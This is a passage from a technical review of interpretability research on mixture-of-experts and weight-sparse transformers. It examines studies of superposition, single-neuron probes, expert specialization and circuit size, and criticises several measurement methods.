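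| Model | Width of each expert | Experts active | Dimensions active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The dense model had the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell towards 1 as the number of experts rose, as predicted. But the dense model also had the lowest loss at every level of sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed with more experts.

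The experts had less superposition than the dense model, but not because they had more dimensions available. They could use only 4 or 5 per input, compared with 20 in the dense model, and they represented fewer features overall. A model can have fewer features per dimension because it has left some features out, as happened in Guo and colleagues' narrowest layers.

Part of the trend may also come from the measure. Chaudhari and colleagues average over the experts using their routing weights, then divide by the number of active experts. If each input's routing weights add up to 1, as their description suggests, this division lowers the scores of models with more active experts. That would affect the models with 10 and 20 experts but not the one with 4.

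Their other comparison is closer to the prediction, because it held the number of active dimensions fixed and added experts. In these very small models, with two or three features, extra experts lowered the average loss and generally reduced the overlap between features. The borders in the phase diagram, which were sharp for the dense model, also became gradual.

Specialization depended partly on the router's starting weights. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models with 10 experts each and counted the features that had almost no overlap with others in the same expert. With ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no such feature. When the router started with a separate set of features for each expert, the number fell to 335. An expert with one such feature handled about 10% of inputs overall, 18% of inputs where that feature was active, and 67% of inputs where it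 was the only active feature.

### Single-neuron probes in released models

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared six dense language models with six mixtures of experts. They used the sparse probes of Gurnee and colleagues to look for 58 properties of text, including parts of speech, elements of program code and parts of LaTeX formulas. They probed every layer of the dense models and every expert in the mixtures, and kept the best result for each property.

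Single-neuron probes often scored nearly perfectly in the mixtures of experts and much lower in the dense models. The difference shrank when probes could use more neurons. OLMoE-1B-7B did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses about seven times as many parameters on each token. Models that activated a smaller share of their experts also tended to score higher. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8.

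The OLMo comparison roughly controls for the total number of parameters, but not for the number of neurons or probes:

| | OLMo-7B | OLMoE-1B-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Dense | Experts | Dense | Experts |
| Layers or experts probed | 32 | 1,024 | 36 | 6,144 |
| Neurons searched | 352,256 | 1,048,576 | 350,208 | 4,718,592 |
| Test tokens per probe, with even routing | 1,250 | about 156 | 1,250 | about 78 |

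The figures in the last row follow from Herbst and colleagues' method. They collected 5,000 tokens for each property and held out a quarter for testing. In the mixtures of experts, they kept only the tokens that the router had sent to the expert under study. Sparser routing therefore gives each probe fewer test tokens, which makes its score noisier. It also often means there are more probes to choose from. The best of 6,144 noisy scores will tend to be higher than the best of 36 precise ones, even if the neurons are equally clear. This bias grows as routing gets sparser, so it could produce some of the trend that Herbst and colleagues report.

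Filtering the tokens can also make the task easier. The score was F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that the probe finds. The original samples had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so a probe that always answers yes would score 0.67. If 90% of the tokens sent to an expert have the property, the same probe would score 0.95. Herbst and colleagues do not mention rebalancing the classes after filtering.

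The results may still be right, because the gap was large across all four categories of properties and an expert's neurons never process the tokens that the router sends elsewhere. But the comparison does not show how much clearer the expert's neurons are. To measure this, researchers could choose the best neuron on one set of tokens and score it on another, using balanced classes and the same number of candidate neurons from each model. They could also test the dense model's neurons on similarly filtered tokens, to separate the router's effect from that of the neurons themselves.

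### Subjects or finer operations

Herbst and colleagues also studied what whole experts do. They gave a language model 20 passages in which an expert had made a large contribution to the residual stream, and asked it to describe the expert's role. Another model then used the description to pick out that expert's passages from among others. For most experts in the layers they studied, the F1 score on this task was above 0.8.

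Most of the descriptions were of narrow operations. One expert completed chemical suffixes such as "-amine", another continued phrases after words such as "and", and a third closed brackets in LaTeX. Some experts matched a subject, including one for patents and legal documents, but Herbst and colleagues conclude that most are better described by a task than by a field such as biology.

They supported this by dividing the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and comparing the tokens that each expert promoted with the average for its layer. In late layers, experts looked much more specialized with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Some increase is almost unavoidable because broad clusters hide differences between the words inside them. But an expert that promoted all the words of a subject in their usual proportions would look only slightly more specialized with finer clusters, so the increase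 is evidence that experts favour particular words within subjects.

Another test tried 30 OLMoE experts on 20 prompts each, written to match the expert's description. The expert usually either contributed the most to the expected word or ranked among the top eight in its layer. But the router chooses only eight experts in each layer, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the expert was chosen. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. Even routing would leave an expert out 87.5% of the time, so this figure is not evidence of specialization. The router also consistently chose experts on the prompts that matched their descriptions, which is better evidence of specialization.

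### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Dividing a layer into experts produces large blocks whose weights are almost all nonzero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead limited the number of individual connections. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The models started dense and gradually became sparser, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also set about three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network.

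They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of neurons and other components, with their connections) that could reach a chosen loss. They replaced every component outside the circuit with its average activation. At the same pretraining loss, a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than a dense model's.

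The circuit for closing strings had 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double. An attention head used the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's output to the end of the string. Another circuit measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Their prediction was correct, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes.

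Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. When they made the weights sparser while keeping the total number of parameters fixed, the circuits became smaller but the loss rose.

Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed lowered the loss and made the circuits smaller. This is the closest transformer equivalent of Kong and colleagues' experiment, and it agrees with their result. As in that experiment, though, the positions of the nonzero weights carry information in addition to their values. When 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits, compared with 16 for the value of a typical weight.

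In the same work, training the sparse models on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. This is evidence against the idea that longer training separates functions more cleanly, although it comes from unusual models trained only on code. Circuit size is also an indirect measure of superposition, since a model could use a larger circuit because it has learned a more accurate method.

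The sparse models still had some polysemantic components, especially in the circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful even in these models, or that the models were not wide enough to avoid it. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can understand the role of a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in such models, a far higher fraction than in dense models.

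### Clearer neurons and removable modules

These studies give reasonable evidence that networks with more neurons and fewer connections per neuron can have clearer neurons, but such networks don't necessarily have removable modules. Suppose a neuron responds only to quotation marks. A model might use it both to close strings and to tell text from commands, so deleting it would damage both abilities. Conversely, an expert full of polysemantic neurons could be a removable module, like the pair of French neurons in the earlier example.

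Gao and colleagues came closest to testing removal. Each circuit could do its task when they replaced everything else with average activations, and the model did the task much worse when they removed only the circuit. But removing a dedicated module must also have little effect on other functions, and these tests measured only the circuit's own task. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only 9, and other functions may well use the rest.

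Experts are easier to remove than neurons in a dense layer, because each one has its own weights and the router already skips most of them. Herbst and colleagues estimated how much experts contributed to particular words, but they did not measure the effect of deleting one. Deleting an expert from OLMoE would directly affect only about an eighth of tokens on average, whatever the expert did, so limited damage would not show that it was a module. The deletion test described earlier would therefore need to compare the expert with others that handle a similar number of tokens.

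Even if experts passed that test, they might be modules for narrow operations rather than whole subjects. Deleting an expert for chemical suffixes, for example, would not remove a model's knowledge of chemistry. If most experts are this narrow, knowledge of a subject is probably spread over many experts in many layers, and some of those experts are also used for other subjects.
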